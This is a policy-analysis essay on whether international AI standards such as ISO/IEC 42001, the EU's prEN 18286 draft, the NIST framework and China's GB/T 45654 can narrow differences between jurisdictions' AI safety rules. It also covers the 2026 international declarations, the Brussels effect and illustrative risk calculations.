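The effect of a federal law would depend on what replaced the state rules. If Congress copied California's approach, developers would have a single set of duties nationwide but would still write their own thresholds. If Congress overrode the state rules without adding duties, Illinois's audits would disappear, and developers' promises to the American public would become voluntary again.

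## Whether international AI standards narrow differences between jurisdictions

Even a single federal law would leave American AI rules different from those in Europe and China. International standards could reduce these differences without a treaty, because a developer could follow the same standard in every country that accepts it. The AI standards published so far give companies a common procedure for managing risk, but each jurisdiction still decides which harms count and who may overrule the company's judgement.

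### Three ways to take over a standard

ISO and the IEC classify national versions of their standards by how closely they follow the original:

- Identical adoption: the national body republishes the text, often in translation, with only small editorial changes.
- Modified adoption: it changes some of the technical content, and marks and explains each change.
- Separate text: it writes its own standard, which may borrow from the international one but doesn't count as an adoption of it.

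Labels for how closely a national standard matches the international text don't show whether anyone has to follow it. Suppose one country republishes a standard word for word but no law refers to it, while another changes two clauses and makes the rest a condition of sale. Companies in the second country have to follow far more of the international text, even though the first country's version is closer to it.

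### What ISO/IEC 42001 fixes and what it leaves open

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and checks that an organisation uses to run its AI work. It applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, from a frontier developer to a hospital that buys software. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it.

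The requirements in the main text are fixed. To claim conformity, an organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess its risks, assess how its systems could affect individuals and society, audit itself and correct the problems it finds.

An annex lists 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality, technical records and information for users. The organisation chooses among them as follows:

1. It sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable.
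2. It assesses its risks against those criteria and decides what to do about each one.
3. It picks the controls it needs, from the annex or elsewhere.
4. It compares its choice with the annex to check that it hasn't overlooked anything.
5. It writes a "statement of applicability" that gives its reasons for including or excluding each listed control.
6. Its management approves the plan and accepts the risk that remains.

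For example, a law firm that only uses another company's chatbot could exclude the control on preparing training data. If two organisations each include 30 of the 38 controls, they might have only 22 in common. Allowing such exclusions is a form of "comply or explain", although the explanation usually goes to an auditor rather than the public.

Developers' freedom to decide how much risk to accept matters most for safety. As under ISO 14001, an auditor could certify both a developer that accepts a 5% chance of its safeguards failing in a given year and one that accepts only 0.1%.

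### How four jurisdictions use it

| Jurisdiction | Version of the text | What it does in law |
|---|---|---|
| China | Identical adoption in 2024, as the national standard GB/T 45081 | Voluntary; separate rules govern AI services |
| UK | Identical adoption, as BS ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary; there is no general AI law for it to support |
| US | Companies mostly use the international text directly | Voluntary at federal level; Colorado's 2024 AI law, as passed, named it as a benchmark |
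| EU | Companies can be certified, but European bodies are writing a separate text for the AI Act | Gives no presumption of conformity with the Act |

China and the UK have converged completely in the wording of their standards. A certificate in either country shows that a company has satisfied an auditor, but not that it meets any legal duty on AI safety there.

Colorado gave ISO/IEC 42001 a more direct legal role. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) describes the state's law as the first comprehensive state AI law for the private sector. The law requires reasonable care to avoid discrimination, and its 2024 text listed the standard among the frameworks on which a company could model its risk programme. Colorado could therefore treat use of the standard as evidence of good management without letting the standard define discrimination.

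The UK may end up with two texts, because its standards body still belongs to CEN and CENELEC and so normally has to publish finished European standards as British ones. Following the European text would then help a British company sell in the EU, but it would have no similar legal effect in the UK.

### Why European bodies wrote their own standard

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to have a quality management system. European committees wrote a separate draft standard for this requirement, prEN 18286, instead of relying on the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, largely because ISO and the Act define "risk" differently.

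ISO management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, and that effect can be positive. The EU AI Act instead defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and its rules for high-risk systems concern harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 200 qualified disabled applicants a year. The company expects complaints and lost recruits to cost it €50,000, while fixing the tool would cost €300,000. If the company's main objective is profit, it could call this a small risk and leave the tool alone. Under the Act, the seriousness of the harm to the applicants doesn't depend on how much it costs the company.

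The two definitions conflict less than they appear to. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of effects on individuals and society, so the company could not ignore the applicants. It could also make fair treatment one of its objectives. But under the standard, management still decides how much weight the applicants' interests get, whereas the Act limits that discretion.

The two texts also differ in scope. A management-system certificate covers an organisation, whereas the Act's duties apply to each high-risk system the organisation sells, so a well-run company can hold the certificate and still sell a dangerous product.

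European bodies could have kept the ISO text and listed its conflicts with EU law. They did this for medical devices in 2012, when the European edition of the risk management standard ISO 14971 included annexes on where it fell short of the law. For example, the international text let manufacturers decide which risks were acceptable. Keeping the ISO text preserved common wording, but manufacturers had to read the standard alongside its exceptions. A separate text is easier to use within the EU but harder to compare with practice elsewhere.

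The numbering of the European drafts suggests that European bodies accept international wording much more readily for technical methods than for legal duties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists seven main drafts that support the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and all seven have purely European numbers. Two supporting drafts, on logging and on evaluating language software, are labelled "prEN ISO/IEC" because they use international texts.

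### How far the European standards have got

The quality management draft was the most advanced in early 2026. Its public enquiry, when national bodies and others can comment, ended in January. The other six main drafts, on risk management, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, data and bias, had not reached that stage. CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026, and decided to let six of the most delayed drafts go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote.

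A standard gives companies the presumption of conformity only after it is published and the Commission cites it. Until then, companies have to work out for themselves how to satisfy the Act.

Narrowing differences between jurisdictions is hardest for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. Nannini and colleagues note that neither the EU AI Act nor the draft standards define agents as a legal category, although several drafts cover relevant problems such as human oversight. They found that the AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026, so companies relied partly on their own interpretation. In a fast-changing field, this gives them wide discretion that the standards don't present as an option. Research on attacks against agents also came too late for the working drafts on cybersecurity.

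None of the seven main drafts covers the duties of companies that make general-purpose models. Those duties are in a different chapter of the Act, and the EU Code serves in place of a standard for them until one is available. ISO/IEC 42001 has no requirements specific to such models either.

When a company builds a recruitment agent on another developer's model, the agent falls under the rules for high-risk systems and the model under the rules for general-purpose models. Even a perfect standard for the agent would barely address whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon.

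### Who judges that a risk is acceptable?

American and Chinese standards differ most clearly over who decides whether a system is safe enough. The main American text is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

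NIST's AI Risk Management Framework does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. It advises stopping development or deployment of a system that presents catastrophic risks until those risks are manageable. But no regulator decides whether a system has reached that point, so the advice restrains only developers who think it has.

China's national standard on generative AI services, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025. It is formally only recommended, but providers have a strong reason to follow it because many public services must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The standard builds on a 2024 technical document that lists 31 risks and sets numerical pass marks. For example, testers must sample at least 1,000 of a model's answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable.

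A chatbot that gives acceptable answers to 940 of 1,000 test questions would pass the Chinese test on this measure. Under the NIST framework, one company could accept that 6% failure rate and another could judge it far too high, and both could say they had followed the framework.

The overall pass rate in the Chinese standard makes providers easier to compare, but it doesn't show that a model is safe from severe misuse, because it counts a mildly offensive answer the same as a dangerous one. Most of the standard's 31 risks also concern content, including political content that the government wants to suppress, and other countries would not want to copy those requirements. The committee behind the standard addresses loss of control and help with weapons in a separate framework, which isn't binding.

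The Act falls between the two. A company that supplies a high-risk system must reduce its risks to an acceptable level. The company usually decides first what is acceptable, but a regulator can disagree and order changes. The three regulatory systems could therefore use the same list of risks and the same tests and still reach different decisions about the same product.

Political choices also affect which harms are assessed. The American government's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the NIST framework. Even if an international committee agrees on how to measure a harm, it has little power to make an unwilling government assess it.

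### Standards as a bridge between legal systems

Business groups, including the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), argue that legal systems can stay different while companies follow the same standards. The ICC's *Harmonised AI standards to reduce fragmented global rules* (2025) says that separate national rules raise compliance costs, keep companies out of some markets and make it harder to innovate across borders, with small companies suffering most. It recommends that governments favour global, industry-driven standards over national or regional ones, and use existing standards in their laws and purchasing.

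In work funded by Google's charitable arm, Faveri and colleagues use the term "regulatory interoperability" for deliberate overlap and consistency between different sets of rules. They cite collections of more than 200 American AI laws and regulations and more than 1,400 international standards related to AI. Companies may reasonably be unsure which of these to follow, or whom to hire to check that they comply.

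Common tests are probably the best use of international standards. Singapore has proposed one, according to Computer Weekly's *Singapore pushes for global standard to test generative AI*. Suppose four countries each require a developer to run a different cybersecurity test, each costing £1 million. With a common test, the developer would pay £1 million instead of £4 million, even if one country required safeguards once a model scored 50 and another only at 70. It would also be clear that the second country was more lenient, which is hard to tell when the tests differ.

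In a policy statement, OpenAI promised to advocate compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities, managing risk, preserving human control, and deciding when development should slow or stop. It also takes part in the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that an initiative called Appia aims to make safety practices work across organisations and jurisdictions.

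OpenAI has also backed an international body with more authority, led by the US and with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He argued that such a body could protect developers from commercial pressure to race unsafely.

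### Why the legal differences may remain

These proposals depend on how much governments are willing to share. Governments need to agree only on the measurement itself to adopt a common measurement of cyber capability, whereas a common rule for stopping development would require agreement on how dangerous a capability is, who may overrule a developer, and what to do if a rival country continues.

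Altman's examples give mixed support to the idea that international standards narrow differences between jurisdictions. Aviation authorities can ground an aircraft and nuclear inspectors rely on legal agreements with states, so neither system works through voluntary standards alone. Finance is less encouraging, because many national authorities used the options in the EU's bank capital rules to treat their own banks leniently.

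The ICC also objects to using standards to advance policy agendas at the expense of technical excellence. This objection is fair when, for example, a file format is written to favour one country's manufacturers. It is less convincing for a standard on acceptable risk, because someone has to decide how much harm to other people is too much. If a committee made up mostly of companies left that decision to companies, that would also be a policy choice.

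Governments that agree on the criteria may still apply them differently, as the authorities that classify chemicals did. AI regulators would be using newer tests than those authorities used, on systems that change more often than chemicals do.

According to Faveri and colleagues, rule-makers who copy an existing rule keep things simple but entrench its flaws, while those who write a better one add to the confusion. In its decision on prEN 18286, for example, the EU accepted more fragmentation to avoid a definition of risk that didn't fit its law.

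International AI standards seem most likely to narrow differences between jurisdictions in vocabulary, test methods and the format of incident reports. They are much less likely to align thresholds unless governments agree on those separately.

### What governments have signed

Three statements from 2026 show how much governments were willing to agree to. At a summit in New Delhi, 86 countries, including the US and China, called for "safe, trustworthy, and robust" AI (The Brussels Times, *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*). In September, the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president published. In November, France hosted a smaller group that agreed on the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

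| Statement | Governments | Main content | US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi | 86 countries | Voluntary initiatives, such as cooperation on research | Both signed |
| September call | 20 countries and the Commission's president | Asks for testing, common standards and a possible new UN institution | Neither signed |
| Paris call | 9 countries, alongside 9 companies | Promises a common evaluation framework, shared findings and ways to shut models down | Neither signed |

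The statement with the most signatories commits them to the least. This is what we would expect if governments avoid signing texts that might constrain them, though three statements on different subjects can't prove a general rule.

The September call consists mostly of requests. It asks companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory" testing before release and independent evaluation. It asks governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

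A government can sign the call for global oversight of frontier AI models without changing any law. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the call isn't binding, doesn't specify the thresholds, and creates neither a UN agency nor a global testing regime. The call also leaves open who would make testing mandatory, which companies can't impose on their competitors.

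Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained the decision to join by saying that AI risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. A small country can regulate how people use AI on its territory, but it has little influence over how an American or Chinese company trains a model.

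### Commitments and qualifications in the Paris call

The Paris call uses stronger verbs. In the version published on Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories commit to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If they do, researchers could compare different developers' models much more easily.

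Developers also commit to having ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. This is one of the clearer promises because it covers models the public never sees. It also names a specific safeguard, whereas the Seoul commitments called for developers to explain how they would respond to intolerable risks.

Other promises leave developers much more discretion. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". This wording lets developers keep their current practice, whether they give outsiders months of access or a few days.

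The call also leaves the choice of safety standards to each government. Signatories promise strict compliance with standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. France could recognise the European standards and Japan different ones, and companies in both countries would be keeping the promise. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, seems to read the call this way. She stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

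*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Paris Call contains no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA considers it too weak. According to BetaKit, nobody has explained how the signatories will enforce it. A common framework could later add both risk limits and compliance checks, but the Call sets no date for finishing one.

### Who stayed out

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting, but the US did not sign. Neither did the Chinese government, Google or Meta. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, so some leading American developers have made international promises that their government has not.

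The signatories also changed considerably between September and November. The Dutch government lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK as signatories in Paris, though early press reports named only six of them. Five of the nine had also signed the September call, but the other 15 September signatories, including Germany, Singapore and Spain, are not on the Paris list. Both texts remained open to new signatories, so governments missing from either list may simply not have decided yet.

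The absence of the US and China matters more than the number of signatories. Rules shared by only those two countries would cover most of the leading frontier developers, while identical rules in Norway and Finland would affect very few models. The US and Chinese governments have discussed AI safety, but mainly with each other, and they pledged further talks in September.

### Britain's plan for the G20

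The UK wants to turn these statements into a broader agreement when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN in September that Britain would work towards common global principles and standards, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026), a Danish news report. In November he named the intended agreement the "Manchester Compact".

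10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes four guardrails for AI. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Most governments could accept these aims, partly because each could decide for itself what counts as a sufficient check.

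The government said that its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026. These standards would go further than the September and Paris texts if they specify particular tests and the results that should trigger safeguards, but they would add little to ISO/IEC 42001 if they only describe good procedures.

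Britain also has to decide how much to concede for American and Chinese support. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico analysis, reports that the compact will need both countries' approval while the American government resists international regulation. Few people know what form the agreement will take. The National reports that the UK has talked of a "coalition of the willing", which could agree on stricter terms because reluctant countries would not have to join. But such a coalition would leave out the most important developers, unless they signed separately as some did in Paris.

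The leaders' summit is due on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Until then, Britain is putting international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This avoids a national rule that a common standard might soon contradict. But if the talks fail, or produce only another list of principles, the UK will have waited a year and still have no such law.

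## How far the older evidence applies to frontier AI and which differences matter for safety

Britain's loss from waiting for an international agreement depends partly on what frontier developers do in the meantime. Most of the evidence on how long differences last under a common standard comes from accountants, building engineers and bank supervisors. Frontier developers have had much less time than these groups to form habits, but they can hide more of what they do.

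### Habits that are only a few years old

AI companies began writing safety frameworks in 2023. According to CSIS, safety was then a priority for many policymakers and developers, and OpenAI was asking governments to license the most powerful models. By contrast, accountants had followed their national methods for decades before IFRS.

Because frontier AI has a short history, old methods should be less likely to persist. Two of the reasons Nobes gives for keeping an old method, inertia and the wish to compare results with earlier years, look weak here because developers often have to replace their tests as new models outgrow them. Experience with the Eurocodes also suggests that people accept a recommended method more readily where they have no strong tradition of their own.

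The other two reasons, cost and motive, don't depend on how long a practice has existed. A developer that has built its own testing software will want to keep using it, and one whose threshold lets it release models early has a commercial reason to defend that threshold. CSIS notes that safety has also become less of a political priority since 2023. Recent practices may be easy to change, but developers could change them for the worse.

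### A dozen companies

Kvaal and Nobes could test for national patterns because they had 232 companies. METR found only 12 published safety frameworks in December 2025, so few that even a large difference between countries could be due to chance. For example, if six of the 12 developers were American, and five of them used a particular test compared with one of the six others, the difference would not be significant at the 5% level. With six of the 12 using the test and nationality making no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time.

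Researchers will therefore have to follow individual developers closely instead of looking for statistical patterns. This limits what they can prove, but it doesn't make persistence more or less likely.

The small number of developers could affect persistence in other ways. A dozen companies can easily watch and copy each other, but each also has more power over whoever drafts the standard. The IASB can ignore one company that dislikes a new inventory rule, whereas a frontier standard that Google rejected would not cover some of the most capable models.

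Customers probably won't force developers to converge either. Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, point out that in some industries a few large buyers can make their suppliers adopt a standard. Buyers of AI models are spread across the economy, so no single group has that much influence.

### One model, many markets

British and Spanish companies could keep different accounting methods because each published its own accounts. A frontier developer often sells the same model in both countries, so it might follow the rules of the strictest large market everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect" when the strict market is the EU. The effect is *de facto* when companies choose to apply EU rules elsewhere, and *de jure* when other governments copy the rules into their laws.

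Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, studied the draft AI Act and expected both kinds for parts of it. They list five conditions that make companies more likely to sell one version worldwide:

- The EU market is too large to abandon.
- EU rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- EU regulators have the skill to write workable rules and enforce them.
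- Customers keep buying even if compliance makes the product dearer or less capable.
- Keeping two versions costs a lot, for instance because the developer has to split them early in development.

The last condition applies to some safety measures much more than others. Suppose an EU rule requires a test that costs €10 million and a filter that costs €50 million a year if it covers every customer. The test costs the same however many countries the developer sells in. But if a fifth of the model's use is in the EU, filtering only that traffic costs €10 million a year. This saves the developer money unless running two versions costs more than €40 million a year.

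We should therefore expect tests of the model itself to spread more easily than safeguards on how people use it. If a developer learns from an EU test that its model can help someone make a weapon, it will also know this when deciding whether to release the model outside Europe, although it could still choose to do so.

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that the AI Act will have the same global effect as the EU's data protection law. Companies can easily vary AI applications by country, and it is much easier for users to switch AI models than social networks. Crum also thinks other governments will find the Act hard to copy, because it mostly sets procedures and leaves many standards for later.

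### What developers have done so far

The best evidence is on release dates. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

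GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, above all data protection law. It attributes nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any delays, but its data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to Figueiredo (2026), the researchers warn that enforcement could still create barriers.

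Most models reached Europe at the same time as the US, as we would expect if developers prefer to sell one product everywhere. However, GovAI measured when companies released their models, not which safeguards they used. A delayed European release shows that a developer was willing to sell a model elsewhere before it was ready for Europe, but not whether the developer later brought the European changes to its other customers.

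GovAI found no publicly released model that a company delayed or withheld in the EU or UK in the first five months of 2026. Some of the most sensitive models, including Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5 Cyber, went only to selected organisations. American export controls also led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. GovAI suggests that American security concerns may now be a bigger obstacle to European access than regulation.

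Companies vary their finished products much more than their models. Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) reports that Apple's new Siri, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots had all launched in the US by October 2026 but were largely missing from the EU. Business Standard's *Regulators refusing to engage* reports that Apple kept its assistant off European iPhones and iPads while planning to offer it on Macs there. The dispute was over the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, not AI safety rules, but it shows that a company can vary one assistant by country and even by device.

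Meta did something similar in Britain. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* reports that talks with the competition regulator led to changes in Muse's terms and conditions, and that Meta promised the data protection regulator a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme.

Company disclosures are weak evidence for the Brussels effect. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that nearly half of the companies that cite the AI Act in their governance disclosures have headquarters outside the EU. But the data cover almost 3,000 companies, few of which can be frontier developers. A company can also cite a law without following it, and some of the foreign companies had to comply because the Act binds those that sell AI in the EU. According to the Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, some American firms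 have responded to EU technology rules by redesigning only their European services.

Few governments have copied the EU AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Peru as the exception and reports that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks.

The EU also has limited power over when a model first goes on sale. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that Europe has no pre-release check and that the American review is voluntary. Both reports can be right if the Commission may evaluate a model before release but the developer doesn't have to wait for its approval.

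None of this evidence shows whether developers apply EU safety requirements when serving customers outside the EU. Researchers could find out by sending the same dangerous requests to the same model from Paris, New York and Singapore, and comparing how often it refuses. They could repeat the test after the Commission's first enforcement decision on safeguards.

### Hidden results and frameworks that developers can rewrite

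Companies disclose their accounting methods, but frontier developers can keep many details of their thresholds and test results from the public. This secrecy makes their choices of thresholds and tests more likely to persist, because customers and journalists can't object to a lenient threshold they can't see, and other developers can't copy a better test they haven't read.

Secrecy could also make developers look more alike than they are. If two frameworks use the same headings, a reader may assume the tests behind them are equally demanding. Ball had the same worry about the IFRS label.

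A company that uses IFRS can't edit the standard, but an AI developer can revise its own safety framework whenever it chooses. Developers are therefore less likely than listed companies to keep an old method just because changing it is difficult. But they can weaken a safeguard as easily as they can adopt a better one, so their practices won't necessarily become more alike.

On balance, habit should matter less and incentives more for frontier AI than they did for accounting. Developers can change course quickly when they have a reason to, and outsiders will often struggle to tell whether the reason was safety.

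### Is it too early for common methods?

Roberts and Ziosi warn against asking traditional standards bodies to write detailed tests for the newest models. They studied standards for fairness in language models, a relatively mature subject in AI governance, and still found little agreement on how to measure it. Researchers have tested ways to measure fairness in systems that sort people into groups, such as job applicants to interview or reject. A language model produces text, which may treat people unfairly in ways that counting interviews would miss.

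Countries also disagree about what is fair. Under an American guideline, a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. An employer that selects 50% of male applicants would pass if it selected at least 40% of female applicants. One interviewee said using a standard with this rule would be illegal in the UK.

ISO standards also take 18 to 36 months to write, so one begun in January 2026 would appear between July 2027 and January 2029. Faster procedures exist, but Roberts and Ziosi think they are still too slow for AI and make it easier for companies to capture the process.

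Roberts and Ziosi recommend that standards bodies concentrate on "trailing-edge" problems, where good practice is well established, and on management processes that auditors can certify. Industry groups and government AI safety institutes would develop the "leading-edge" tests. Roberts and Ziosi want these organisations to work together because overlapping rules let companies pick whichever suits them.

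The findings on fairness apply only partly to severe risks. Almost everyone agrees that a model shouldn't help terrorists make a pathogen, so there is less dispute about the aim than there is with fairness. But tests for such capabilities are also new, and someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Crum argues more directly for parallel trials, using a theory called "experimentalist governance". Governments that share broad goals but don't know which rules work best each try their own approach, watch the others and copy what succeeds. Their rules may converge over time, or stay different where local conditions differ.

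Using different tests can also catch dangers that a single test would miss. Suppose three governments each test the same model, and each test has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous capability. If they all use the same test and it fails the same way each time, the chance that they all miss the danger is still 30%. If they use three different tests with independent errors, it falls to 2.7%. The extra tests would cause more false alarms, though. If each wrongly flags 10% of safe models, at least one of the three would flag a safe model 27% of the time.

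Parallel trials are much less useful for learning how often a rare disaster happens. A developer with a 5% chance of a severe incident each year has a 60% chance of avoiding one for ten years, and a developer with a 1% annual chance has a 90% chance. We would therefore learn little about which developer had the better safeguards from ten years without an incident. Governments would have to learn from near misses and test results instead, which they can do only if developers disclose them.

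### The least careful developer

The case for narrowing differences between countries' rules starts from the fact that harm from AI can cross borders. A model that helps someone spread a contagious disease can harm people in countries with much stricter rules, whereas a weak column endangers only people in or near the building.

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that rival powers already worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. It also says support is growing for testing models before release, and suggests a common deadline of about 72 hours for reporting serious incidents.

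The piece overstates the agreement when it calls these risks undisputed. None of the three American state laws names manipulation, for example, and the federal plan for early access to models is voluntary.

An example shows why the least careful developer matters so much. Suppose developers A and B each have a 1% chance of causing a severe incident in a given year, and C has a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that all three avoid an incident is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 93.1%, so the chance of at least one incident is about 6.9%.

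| Yearly risk at A, B and C | Chance of at least one incident |
|---|---|
| 1%, 1% and 5% | 6.9% |
| 1%, 1% and 1% | 3.0% |
| 0.5%, 0.5% and 5% | 5.9% |
| 3%, 3% and 3% | 8.7% |

Lowering C's risk to the level of the others cuts the total risk by more than half. If A and B instead halve their risks, the total falls by only about one percentage point. Convergence alone is not enough, because a common standard that brought all three developers to 3% would make an incident more likely (bottom row).

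These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody can measure a developer's yearly risk this precisely. The example also treats all incidents as equally harmful.

Assuming independence leaves out more serious problems. Developers compete, so A and B might take more risks if they see C getting ahead, or C's customers might move to a fourth developer if C becomes more careful. Developers may also share the same weaknesses. If all three have a 1% annual risk but rely on the same faulty test and always fail together, the chance of at least one incident in a year is 1%, compared with 3.0% if their failures were independent. But the chance of all three having an incident in the same year rises from one in a million to one in a hundred. A faulty common test would probably also raise each developer's own risk. The possibility of shared failures is a good reason to keep some variety in the tests,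 even if every developer has to meet the same minimum level of safety.

### Which differences to narrow

The two sides disagree less if we separate four kinds of difference. Neither Crum nor Roberts and Ziosi make this division, so the table shows what their general arguments seem to imply for each kind.

| Difference | Example | Those who favour parallel trials | Those who favour common rules |
|---|---|---|---|
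| Format | What an incident report has to include | Fix it, so that people can compare the trials | Fix it |
| Measurement method | The tasks and tools in a cyberattack test | Leave it open | Fix one shared test and leave extra tests open |
| Threshold level | The score that requires stronger safeguards | Leave it open until the tests improve | Fix a minimum and leave stricter levels open |
| Response | Whether a developer delays a release or limits access | Leave it open, but publish the results | Fix a minimum and leave stronger responses open |

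A common report format is the easiest thing to agree on, but it does little for safety by itself. If C adopts the template that A and B use, C's risk stays at 5% unless someone reads the reports and makes C improve.

Differences in how developers respond to test results matter most directly for safety. Two developers might use the same test and threshold, but one might restrict a dangerous model to vetted users while the other adds a warning and releases it to everyone. Differences in thresholds matter almost as much, since a developer that sets its threshold too high may never have to respond.

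A common minimum threshold means little if developers measure risk differently, as in the earlier example of two developers' cyberattack tests. Governments could require every developer to run one shared test alongside its own, and base the minimum on the shared test. Developers could still improve their own methods, and researchers could see whether those methods find dangers that the shared test misses.

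A poor shared test could still do harm, either by passing a dangerous model or by delaying a safe one. Roberts and Ziosi's concerns about speed are a good reason to let an AI safety institute maintain the test, because the institute could replace it faster than ISO. The minimum could also have an expiry date, so that governments would have to review it. But waiting for a better test is also risky. If C's risk stayed at 5% a year for the three years that an ISO standard can take, C alone would have about a 14% chance of causing an incident before the standard appeared.
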